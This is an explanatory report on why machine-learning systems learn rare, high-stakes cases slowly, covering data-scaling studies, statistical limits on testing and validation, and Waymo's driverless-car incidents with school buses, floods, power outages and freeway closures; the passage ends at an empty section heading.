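# Rare, High-Stakes Situations and the Limits of Scaling AI

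## What is the long tail, and why do models learn rare cases slowly?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. In most large datasets, a few kinds of case make up most of the examples, and a very large number of other kinds appear only a few times each. Researchers call these rare kinds the long tail, after the shape of the graph of how often each kind occurs. Models usually do well on the common kinds and worse on the rare ones. In driving or medicine, a mistake on a rare case may kill someone.

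On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, slowing traffic so that debris could be cleared from the road. In a traffic break, an officer switches on the car's lights and weaves from side to side to bring the vehicles behind down to a safe speed while someone removes the hazard ahead, as a patrol sergeant explained in ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP*. It usually lasts a minute or two, and the Utah Highway Patrol tells drivers not to pass in *Traffic Slow Downs*. A driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to pass and stayed back only after officers blocked it with their cars, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. California barred Waymo from its freeways five days later, but the state based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on repeated incursions into construction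 zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Neither the Police1 nor the CBS News report gives the number of traffic breaks in the software's training data, so scarcity is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the error.

In a clinic, for example, a patient might complain of tiredness, weight loss and dizziness on standing up. Most people with these symptoms have a common condition, but a few have Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands stop making enough cortisol. If the disease is untreated, an infection or an operation can set off a sudden, potentially fatal crisis. A model trained on the records of one ordinary clinic would have thousands of tired patients to learn from and perhaps none with Addison's.

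### Three ways for a case to be rare

In this report, a rare case is one of a kind that seldom or never appears in the training data. The long tail is all of these kinds together. Each is rare, but combined they make up a real share of what happens. For example, if there are 10,000 kinds of odd traffic situation and each occurs once in ten million journeys, about one journey in a thousand contains one of them.

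The term is often used more loosely. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) complain that people in the industry constantly talk about a "long-tail challenge" without defining it, and usually mean the seemingly endless supply of improbable, dangerous driving scenarios. They say that detecting rare diseases is a similar problem. Long tails also occur in data that has nothing to do with danger. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, an open language model. The United States, France and a few others appear very often, and the vast majority appear far less. The counts roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank.

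The word "rare" covers at least three different problems. One is the rare category, a single thing with few examples, such as Addison's disease. The obvious remedy, in principle, is to find more examples, though that is expensive.

The traffic break is a rare combination of common parts. Patrol cars, flashing lights, slow traffic and an open lane are all everyday sights, but what they mean together is harder to recognize. Nobody can collect examples of every combination, because a thousand kinds of object make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Models therefore need to work out new combinations from parts they already know, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed.

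Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, report a hopeful result for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They tested models on images whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all together. The models found the right image for a caption about as often as they did with familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success. On this measure, an object seen a million times paired with one seen a hundred times counts the same as two objects seen 10,000 times each, so the rarer object lowers the expected performance on the pair.

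In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) found much less encouraging results for actions. They counted the verbs, nouns and verb-noun pairs in the training data of EgoVLPv2, a 2023 model that matches first-person video with text, and then tested the model on kitchen scenes. They scored its text-to-video searches on a scale up to 100, with higher scores for ranking the right clips higher. The model scored 24.30 on pairs it had seen in training, but only 14.92 on new pairs of familiar words, no better than the 14.98 it scored when the verb or the noun was itself new.

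The two results are compatible. An image search can succeed by checking for a dog and then for a skateboard, whatever the dog is doing. To tell a person cutting an onion from a person washing one, a model has to identify the action, and EgoVLPv2 distinguished right from wrong nouns far more sharply than right from wrong verbs. Wiedemer and colleagues expected that more complex combinations might not follow their pattern. A traffic break seems more like the onion example because recognizing it depends on what the patrol car is doing, although neither team tested driving.

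The strongest storm yet is rare in a third way, because it is stronger than any storm on record, however many the record holds. Storms are a familiar category, and wind, pressure and rain are familiar parts, but a model has to extrapolate from weaker storms to a strength at which nobody could have checked its predictions.

### The log-linear trend

The best-known measurement of how much a model gains from more examples of something comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. "Zero-shot" means using a model on a task it wasn't specifically trained for. The researchers suspected that much zero-shot success came from tasks whose contents were already plentiful in the training data.

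They drew 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. Most were objects, but some were scenes or actions, such as brushing teeth. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs each. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging program found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts (the concept frequency) with the scores of 34 models, made up of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

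The scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the count. In symbols:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*)

In this log-linear trend, *n* is the number of training examples that contain the concept, *a* is a starting level, and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in examples. Going from 10 examples to 100 requires only 90 new ones, but the same improvement requires 900,000 when going from 100,000 to a million.

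Two checks make the pattern less likely to be an accident of the data. Training sets are more likely to contain near-copies of test images for frequent concepts, so the researchers examined a model trained on a set of 200 million images without the 50 million most similar to the test images. Scores dropped, but the pattern remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

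More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared at all, relative to the size of the datasets. Concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others, which suggests that collecting more web data would add more of the same mix. The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. The gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

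The study compares different concepts at one point in time, so it doesn't show how the score for a single concept changes as examples are added. Some rare concepts may simply be hard to recognize. A wormsnake resembles other small brown snakes, which could explain part of its low score.

To see what the trend would imply, suppose a concept appears once in every ten million items of a general collection. Suppose also that accuracy on it is 30% with 100 examples and rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in examples.

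| Examples of the concept | Accuracy | Size of collection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 1 billion items |
| 1,000 | 40% | 10 billion |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100 billion |
| 100,000 | 60% | 1 trillion |

Raising accuracy from 30% to 60% takes 100,000 examples and a collection of a trillion items, and the model is still wrong four times in ten. The last column assumes that the collection grows without changing its mix. Someone who knows in advance that the concept matters can photograph it, which takes far less effort. This is much easier to do for a named disease than for a combination that nobody has thought of.

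### Does the trend hold in newer models?

Those results are for image models from 2024 and earlier. In work from 2025 and 2026, frequency still matters in newer and larger models, but the straight line holds over only part of the range.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored whether the references were real and relevant. Without access to the training data, they used the number of published works on each topic as a stand-in for its frequency. Quality followed an S-curve in the logarithms of model size and topic frequency. At the bottom of the curve, small models fabricated references from a template. Quality followed the log-linear trend in the middle and levelled off at the top. Size and frequency together explained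 about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit the curve.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best scorer, reached 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. But each score is based on ten references, and across all 24 topics this model's quality had almost no correlation with frequency (0.02). Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the model gets most topics right and leaves little variation for frequency to explain. If so, scale has limited the problem to rarer topics without removing it, though one very obscure topic is weak evidence for this.

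For older language models whose training text is public, researchers can directly count how often a subject appears in that text. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on factual questions rose with the logarithm of that count for every such model tested.

The largest relevant experiment on images is *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). Its largest model scored 70.4% on ImageNet when trained on a billion distinct image-text pairs, 74.4% with ten billion and 75.1% with a hundred billion. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, the model had to recognise the place and scored 35.4, 40.9 and 46.3. Scores on the familiar objects had nearly stopped improving, while scores on the less familiar homes still rose about five points with each tenfold increase in data.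 Three results are weak evidence of a trend, and the smallest dataset had to be repeated many times during training, which probably lowered the first score in each series.

### Why the stakes change the picture

A model that cannot recognise a wormsnake does little damage. Whether a rare case matters depends on what a mistake costs, and the standard way to put this together is a product:

expected harm = frequency × chance of error × cost of an error

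The total for a system is the sum over all the kinds of case it meets. "Frequency" here means how often a case arises in use, which can differ from how often it appears in the training data. For example, homes in a poor country are rare in a web collection, even though they are ordinary to the people who live in them.

Rarity alone usually makes a kind of case less important. In the made-up example above, the error rate is 40% with 100,000 examples and 70% with 100. If cases arise in use in the same proportions, the rare kind is 1,000 times less frequent but less than twice as error-prone, so it does about 570 times less harm if every mistake is equally harmful. Rare cases can still do as much harm as the common kind if there are about 570 such rare kinds, as there can be in a long tail, or if each mistake is 570 times as harmful. Dangerous driving situations are both varied and unusually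 harmful when handled badly. Liu and Feng note that human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles, and that such rarity makes the training signal noisier.

Average scores hide this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system makes a million decisions and all but 100 are routine. It gets one routine decision in a thousand wrong, and each of those mistakes does one unit of harm. It gets half of the rare decisions wrong, and each of those mistakes does 1,000 units of harm. That makes about 1,050 mistakes, an error rate of roughly 0.1%, which sounds excellent. The 50 rare mistakes account for 98% of the harm. If engineers now cut the routine errors tenfold, the overall error rate falls sevenfold, to about 0.015%, but the expected harm falls by less than 2%.

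The calculation also requires knowing how often a case occurs and how much harm results from missing it. Doctors have at least rough figures for both in Addison's disease. Nobody has them for an unforeseen combination of circumstances on the freeway, and for a storm more severe than any on record, both the frequency and the damage are extrapolated.

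## How fast does the need for data grow as an event becomes rarer?

If a known kind of event becomes ten times rarer, developers have to record about ten times as many cases to collect the same number of examples. Finding kinds of events that nobody has listed takes longer. A model then has to learn from the few examples it gets, and developers have to prove that it handles such events. The data needed for each of these tasks grows at a different rate as events become rarer.

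### Meeting cases of a new kind

It may seem impossible to say how often a system will meet something it has never met. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets there with a simple count:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases seen

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 odd traffic situations, and 300 kinds of situation appear in the log exactly once. The chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 300/10,000, or 3%. If we take one situation out of the log at random, its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of those 300, which has a 3% chance. The next situation will be compared with 10,000 situations instead of 9,999, so its chance of being new is almost the same.

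The estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the logged cases, so it fails if the fleet moves to a snowy city. It also depends on how finely people sort the cases, since "animal on the road" is one kind of case but becomes many if they sort by species. A new kind of case doesn't always cause a failure. For example, Wiedemer and colleagues' image models coped well with new combinations of familiar objects.

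The unseen share falls as the log grows, at a rate that depends on the shape of the tail. With a short, fixed list of kinds, it falls exponentially. If there are 20 equally common kinds, each case has a 95% chance of missing any given kind, so the unseen share after *n* cases is 0.95ⁿ. It is 0.6% after 100 cases and halves about every 14 cases.

The need for data grows much faster under a power law. Suppose the frequency of the *k*-th most common kind of case is proportional to *k*^(−1.5). After *n* cases, the kinds seen so far are roughly those with a frequency above 1/*n*, which are the first *n*^(2/3) kinds, up to a constant factor. All the kinds beyond rank *K* together make up a share proportional to 1/√*K*. Setting *K* to *n*^(2/3) gives an unseen share proportional to *n*^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. The unseen share is about 9.4% after a thousand cases, 0.94%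 after a million and 0.094% after a billion.

Halving the unseen share takes four times as much data if the exponent is 2, and 64 times as much if it is 1.2. The exponent is hard to measure because the far end of the tail has the fewest observations.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses a similar calculation to argue against relying on road testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines developers testing a car for a billion miles, with an unsafe surprise once every million miles. They see about 1,000 surprises and fix the cause of each. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

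| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind appears | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| What a billion test miles reveal | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 fixes make the car 1% better. Seeing even half the kinds would take about 69 billion miles. Developers can find out whether they face 100 kinds or 100,000 by using the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next surprise will be new from the share of surprises that are the only one of their kind so far. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so that chance would be about 99%. With 100 kinds, it would be close to zero.

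Koopman calls the result a ceiling, but his slides put a question mark after the claim that the real world has a heavy tail. The accompanying abstract, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), says only that such a tail "could" defeat a simple process of driving, failing and fixing. The second example is also an extreme case, because every kind of surprise is equally rare and there are no common ones to fix first. If surprises followed the power law above, early fixes would help a lot, but progress would then slow because each halving of the surprise rate would take eight times as many miles. No company can keep multiplying its mileage by eight, so there would still be a ceiling in practice.

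The calculation also assumes that every fix works, and works only on its own kind of surprise. A car that has learned to stay behind a weaving patrol car may also do better behind a weaving tow truck, which would leave fewer kinds to fix. But a fix may also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points to reports that extra training failed to get Waymo's cars to stop reliably for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from a system trained as a single network from sensors to steering.

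### Learning from the few that turn up

Even when the data includes rare cases, a model can have trouble learning from them because they are mixed in with so much ordinary driving. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity" and prove a theorem about it.

Training changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. At each step the software estimates the gradient, which is how much the average result would change with a small change in each parameter. It can't average over all possible driving, so it averages over a sample of *n* cases. The estimate would differ from one sample to another, and its variance measures how much.

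For a single parameter, let *Y* be the gradient from one case, μ its true average, and *p* the share of cases that are safety-critical. The first assumption is that normal cases contribute nothing to the expected gradient. Individual normal cases may push the parameter up or down, but these pushes cancel on average.

We can then estimate μ in two ways. The usual way is to average *Y* over all *n* cases. The alternative is to set *Y* to zero in every normal case, then average over all *n* cases. Both estimates have expected value μ, because the normal cases cancel out on average. The first is noisier because they don't cancel exactly in a finite sample.

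The second assumption makes it possible to say how much noisier. It is that the squared gradient is independent of whether a case is critical, so critical cases contribute a share *p* of the average squared gradient, written E[*Y*²]. The variances, before dividing by *n*, are:

all cases: E[*Y*²] − μ²

critical cases only: *p* E[*Y*²] − μ²

Since *p* is at most 1, the second line is no greater than *p* times the first. The variance of the usual estimate is therefore at least 1/*p* times that of the critical-only estimate. If one case in a million is critical, it is at least a million times as large.

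Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, which sounds worse than it is because they define rarity as a logarithm. One case in a million has rarity 6, and a factor that is exponential in rarity is proportional to 1/*p*. They also say that the variance of the usual estimate grows with rarity as long as the variance of the critical-only estimate doesn't shrink. But their second assumption makes the critical-only variance shrink roughly in proportion to *p*, so the noise in the usual estimate stays about the same as events become rarer, while the signal gets weaker. In the 2022 version of the paper, they do identify the low signal-to-noise ratio as a further problem.

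Suppose one case in 1,000 is critical and every case pushes the parameter by one unit. A sample of a million cases contains 1,000 critical ones, and if they all push the same way, their total is 1,000. The other 999,000 push up or down at random, and their total is typically also about 1,000 in one direction or the other, because random pushes add up as the square root of their number. So with a million cases, the signal only just matches the noise. If critical cases become ten times rarer, matching the noise takes 100 million cases. Under these assumptions, the data needed for learning from an unsorted sample grows with the square of 1/*p*. If developers can pick out the critical cases, it grows only in proportion to 1/*p*, because they must search about 1/*p* cases to find each one.

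Neither assumption holds exactly, and Liu and Feng say that neither has to. They illustrate the first with simulated vehicles trained to behave dangerously around a car under test, which learn almost nothing about how to do so from stretches where nothing dangerous happens. The first assumption is harder to accept for a complete driving system, at least early in training, because ordinary driving teaches a model to steer and to recognise pedestrians, and it needs both skills in an emergency. The assumption is more plausible once the model has learned most of what ordinary driving can teach.

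The paper defends the second assumption mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random and the model does badly on everything. That assumption is probably no longer plausible by the time the first one is. A trained model makes small errors on familiar cases and large ones on unfamiliar cases, so rare cases tend to produce larger gradients. If their squared gradients are 100 times as large, the factor of a million falls to about 10,000. That is still a serious handicap, but the theorem is better as evidence that ordinary data can outweigh rare cases than as a guide to how much data a real system needs.

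Training on the critical cases alone, as the theorem seems to suggest, requires deciding which cases are critical, and that is difficult. According to Liu and Feng, a model needs near misses in which the driver did the right thing as well as crashes. In a crash recording, the minutes before anything goes wrong may contain nothing useful. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried sorting cases in stages. They discarded the obviously harmless cases, trained a classifier on the rest, and then tuned it using only episodes that ended in a critical event. The method did better than older ones when ordinary cases outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to one, but the tests were two simple simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and keeping a two-legged robot upright. Liu and Feng say the ratio in driving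 is often more than a million to one.

They also say that it doesn't matter whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail, which seems to contradict Koopman. Their theorem uses only *p*, the total share of critical cases, so it gives the same answer for 100 kinds of danger as for 100,000. That is reasonable for studying how ordinary data obscures critical data. But the theorem doesn't address whether the critical data includes the kind of danger the car will meet next, and the shape of the tail is decisive for that question.

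### Proving that the system is safe enough

Even if a system has learned to handle rare dangers, someone has to show it. Suppose it fails with probability *F* on each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record of *n* miles is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *F*. Setting it equal to 5% gives:

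*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

By the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred such trials show only that it is below about 3%.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the researchers had ignored similar work on aircraft systems from almost a quarter of a century earlier.

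The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths is safer, they would need about 11 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common, so showing the same 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

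Stricter safety targets also require more data. Liu and Feng mention calls for cars up to 100 times safer than human drivers, with less than one death per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, showing that cars meet this target takes 30 billion miles without a death. One proposed shortcut is importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for it.

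Real fleets have now reached the lower of these figures. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. That is enough to compare injuries, and the company counts 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Deaths are too rare to compare over this distance, since at the 2013 rate human drivers would have had about three, with about a 5% chance of having none. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

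That could change fairly soon if the cars are much safer than people. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles in the latest quarter, according to Clubic. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 55 years, but a large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. If a fleet cuts deaths by 80%, there is a better than 80% chance of showing that it is safer than the 2013 average within about 580 million miles. Waymo would reach that total roughly a year and a half after June 2026.

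The 2013 average may be the wrong comparison, though, because it covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. Waymo instead compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that any software update or change in driving conditions may invalidate the evidence from earlier miles. A company that updates its software every few weeks never accumulates hundreds of millions of miles on one version, so it has to argue that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

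Unlike fixing surprises one by one, using a long driving record to judge safety doesn't require a list of what might go wrong. The record puts an upper limit on the combined risk from every kind of danger, including kinds that haven't come up yet, provided that future miles resemble past ones. But it provides little evidence of how the car would handle any particular rare danger. For example, a kind of surprise that appears once in 100 billion miles has about a 0.3% chance of having appeared in Waymo's miles so far.

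The rule of three also assumes that each mile is an independent trial, but an earthquake or a citywide power cut puts every car in the area in the same unfamiliar situation at once. Millions of miles driven in a city between two earthquakes don't test how the cars handle an earthquake.

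## What has happened when driverless cars met unusual situations?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. But since August 2025 they have also driven past stopped school buses, stalled at dark traffic lights, entered deep water and driven into closed freeway lanes. Few of these mistakes ended in a crash, so they are consistent with the low injury-crash rate. Some happened again after Waymo released a fix. The causes Waymo has given are mostly wrong priorities and poor recognition by the cars, and never a shortage of training examples.

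### The average record

Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over its fleet's 271 million driverless miles. By its count, its cars had about three. For injuries of any severity, the gap varies a lot with the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
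| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Hitting a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The human figures come from state records of miles driven and police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. The company counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark differs greatly by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

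Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with only sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but Waymo says that data on how far such people drive are difficult to get.

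Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, also compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas and years. They found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026; ADS stands for automated driving system). That is less than the 82% figure, but it includes minor crashes, for which Waymo's own researchers had also found a smaller difference.

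Jang compared the types of crash that people and driverless cars have, using reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This fits Waymo's table, where rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement, because careful driving does less to stop other people from hitting the car.

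Jang also found that the injury figures were biased, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The figure for driverless cars rose to 44% when a passenger was aboard. Empty seats therefore probably explain some of Waymo's reduction in injuries. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because airbag deployments also fell by 82%, and those should depend much less on whether anyone is aboard.

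Newer cars don't explain the gap either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance, summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest vehicles. The reinsurer Swiss Re did that study with Waymo, which makes it less independent than the insurance institute's.

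Much less evidence is available about other companies. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, and NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin. But only a few operators publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for the rest. Waymo's cars accounted for 79% of the 576 driverless crashes in Jang's comparison, which covers 2021 to 2024.

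### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around such a bus, close to where children were getting off.

Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between stopping for school buses and software features that keep a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, it sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form for Waymo's December recall of 3,067 cars. The recall is a software update, which Waymo installs itself because it owns all the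 cars.

Waymo had already updated its fleet between 5 and 17 November to make the cars prioritize staying stopped for school buses. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, and no collisions. But the school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin alone by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Either Waymo's count was incomplete or some of the violations had another cause.

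The district had asked Waymo on 20 November to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. According to the district, the company refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo cited a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and a twelvefold reduction in those involving pedestrians, but these averages don't show how the cars behave around school buses.

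On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The violations continued after November 2025, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only two months before the fix, while the period afterwards could be as long as a year.

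At least one of the later school bus incidents involved a human error. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

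The car had stopped correctly, and its software had sent the right question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

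In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, they would have driven about 30 million miles between the start of the school year, assumed to be mid-August, and 1 December. By then, Austin's school district had reported 20 school-bus violations and Atlanta's had reported six, or roughly 0.9 per million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, so known school-bus violations were about as common as injury crashes, even though only two school districts had supplied counts.

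The crash statistics include none of these violations because none led to a collision. Twenty-six violations without a collision are only weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three they show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per violation.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The girl got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between it and the car ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Children rarely run out in front of any given car, but the danger is easier to foresee outside an elementary school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the location and time of day.

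### The San Francisco power outage

In December 2025, a fire cut power in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stalled at the lights and blocked streets, and one emergency vehicle was delayed 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. These figures come from Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* and may be unreliable, because the news aggregator's account of the remote-assistant error differs from the NTSB's.

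A single dark traffic light is simple to handle because drivers learn to treat it as a stop sign, but a blackout is harder because it affects so many intersections at once. A remote assistant can help one stalled car, but a company could run short of assistants if its whole fleet needs help at the same time. This is only a possible explanation for the stalled cars, since neither Head Topics nor CBS News gives a technical cause. They also don't describe a fix, so it's impossible to judge whether one has worked.

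The outage also shows a harm that crash statistics don't measure. A car that stops when its software is uncertain is less likely to hit anything, but dozens of stopped cars can delay an ambulance.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed the car. The flood swept the car into a creek, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026).

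The software flagged the danger but then made the wrong decision, so perception was at least partly successful here. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the software slowed for a possibly impassable lane on faster roads but didn't stop. The right choice isn't always obvious, since stopping in fast traffic is dangerous too and most water on a road is shallow. Deep floods are also much rarer than school buses or roadworks, and no company would drive cars into them just to collect examples. Too little data may therefore have contributed to the error, although Waymo doesn't give it as a cause.

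Waymo's first response, on the day of the accident, was to use weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where its cars might meet deep water on a fast road. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the places and conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. The recall covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May. The April limits apparently weren't enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

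### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its operation handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

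One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride that month, his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. The police chased it before it left the highway.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the fault to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. It says the cars in Phoenix did not recognize the closure signs, but leaves both explanations open for the Bay Area.

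The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the incidents came after the company's earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and that it continued to operate safely on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week. It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. It had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its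 self-driving cars*).

Waymo may well be right about surface streets, but that doesn't address the state's concern. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison in the table can't show whether the cars are safer than people on freeways.

The traffic break may also show how narrow a fix can be. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone. The officers on Interstate 280 were dealing with debris, not construction, so the improvement may not have applied. If so, the fix worked only on the kind of surprise it was made for, as Koopman's calculation assumes.

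### How much of this comes from a shortage of data?

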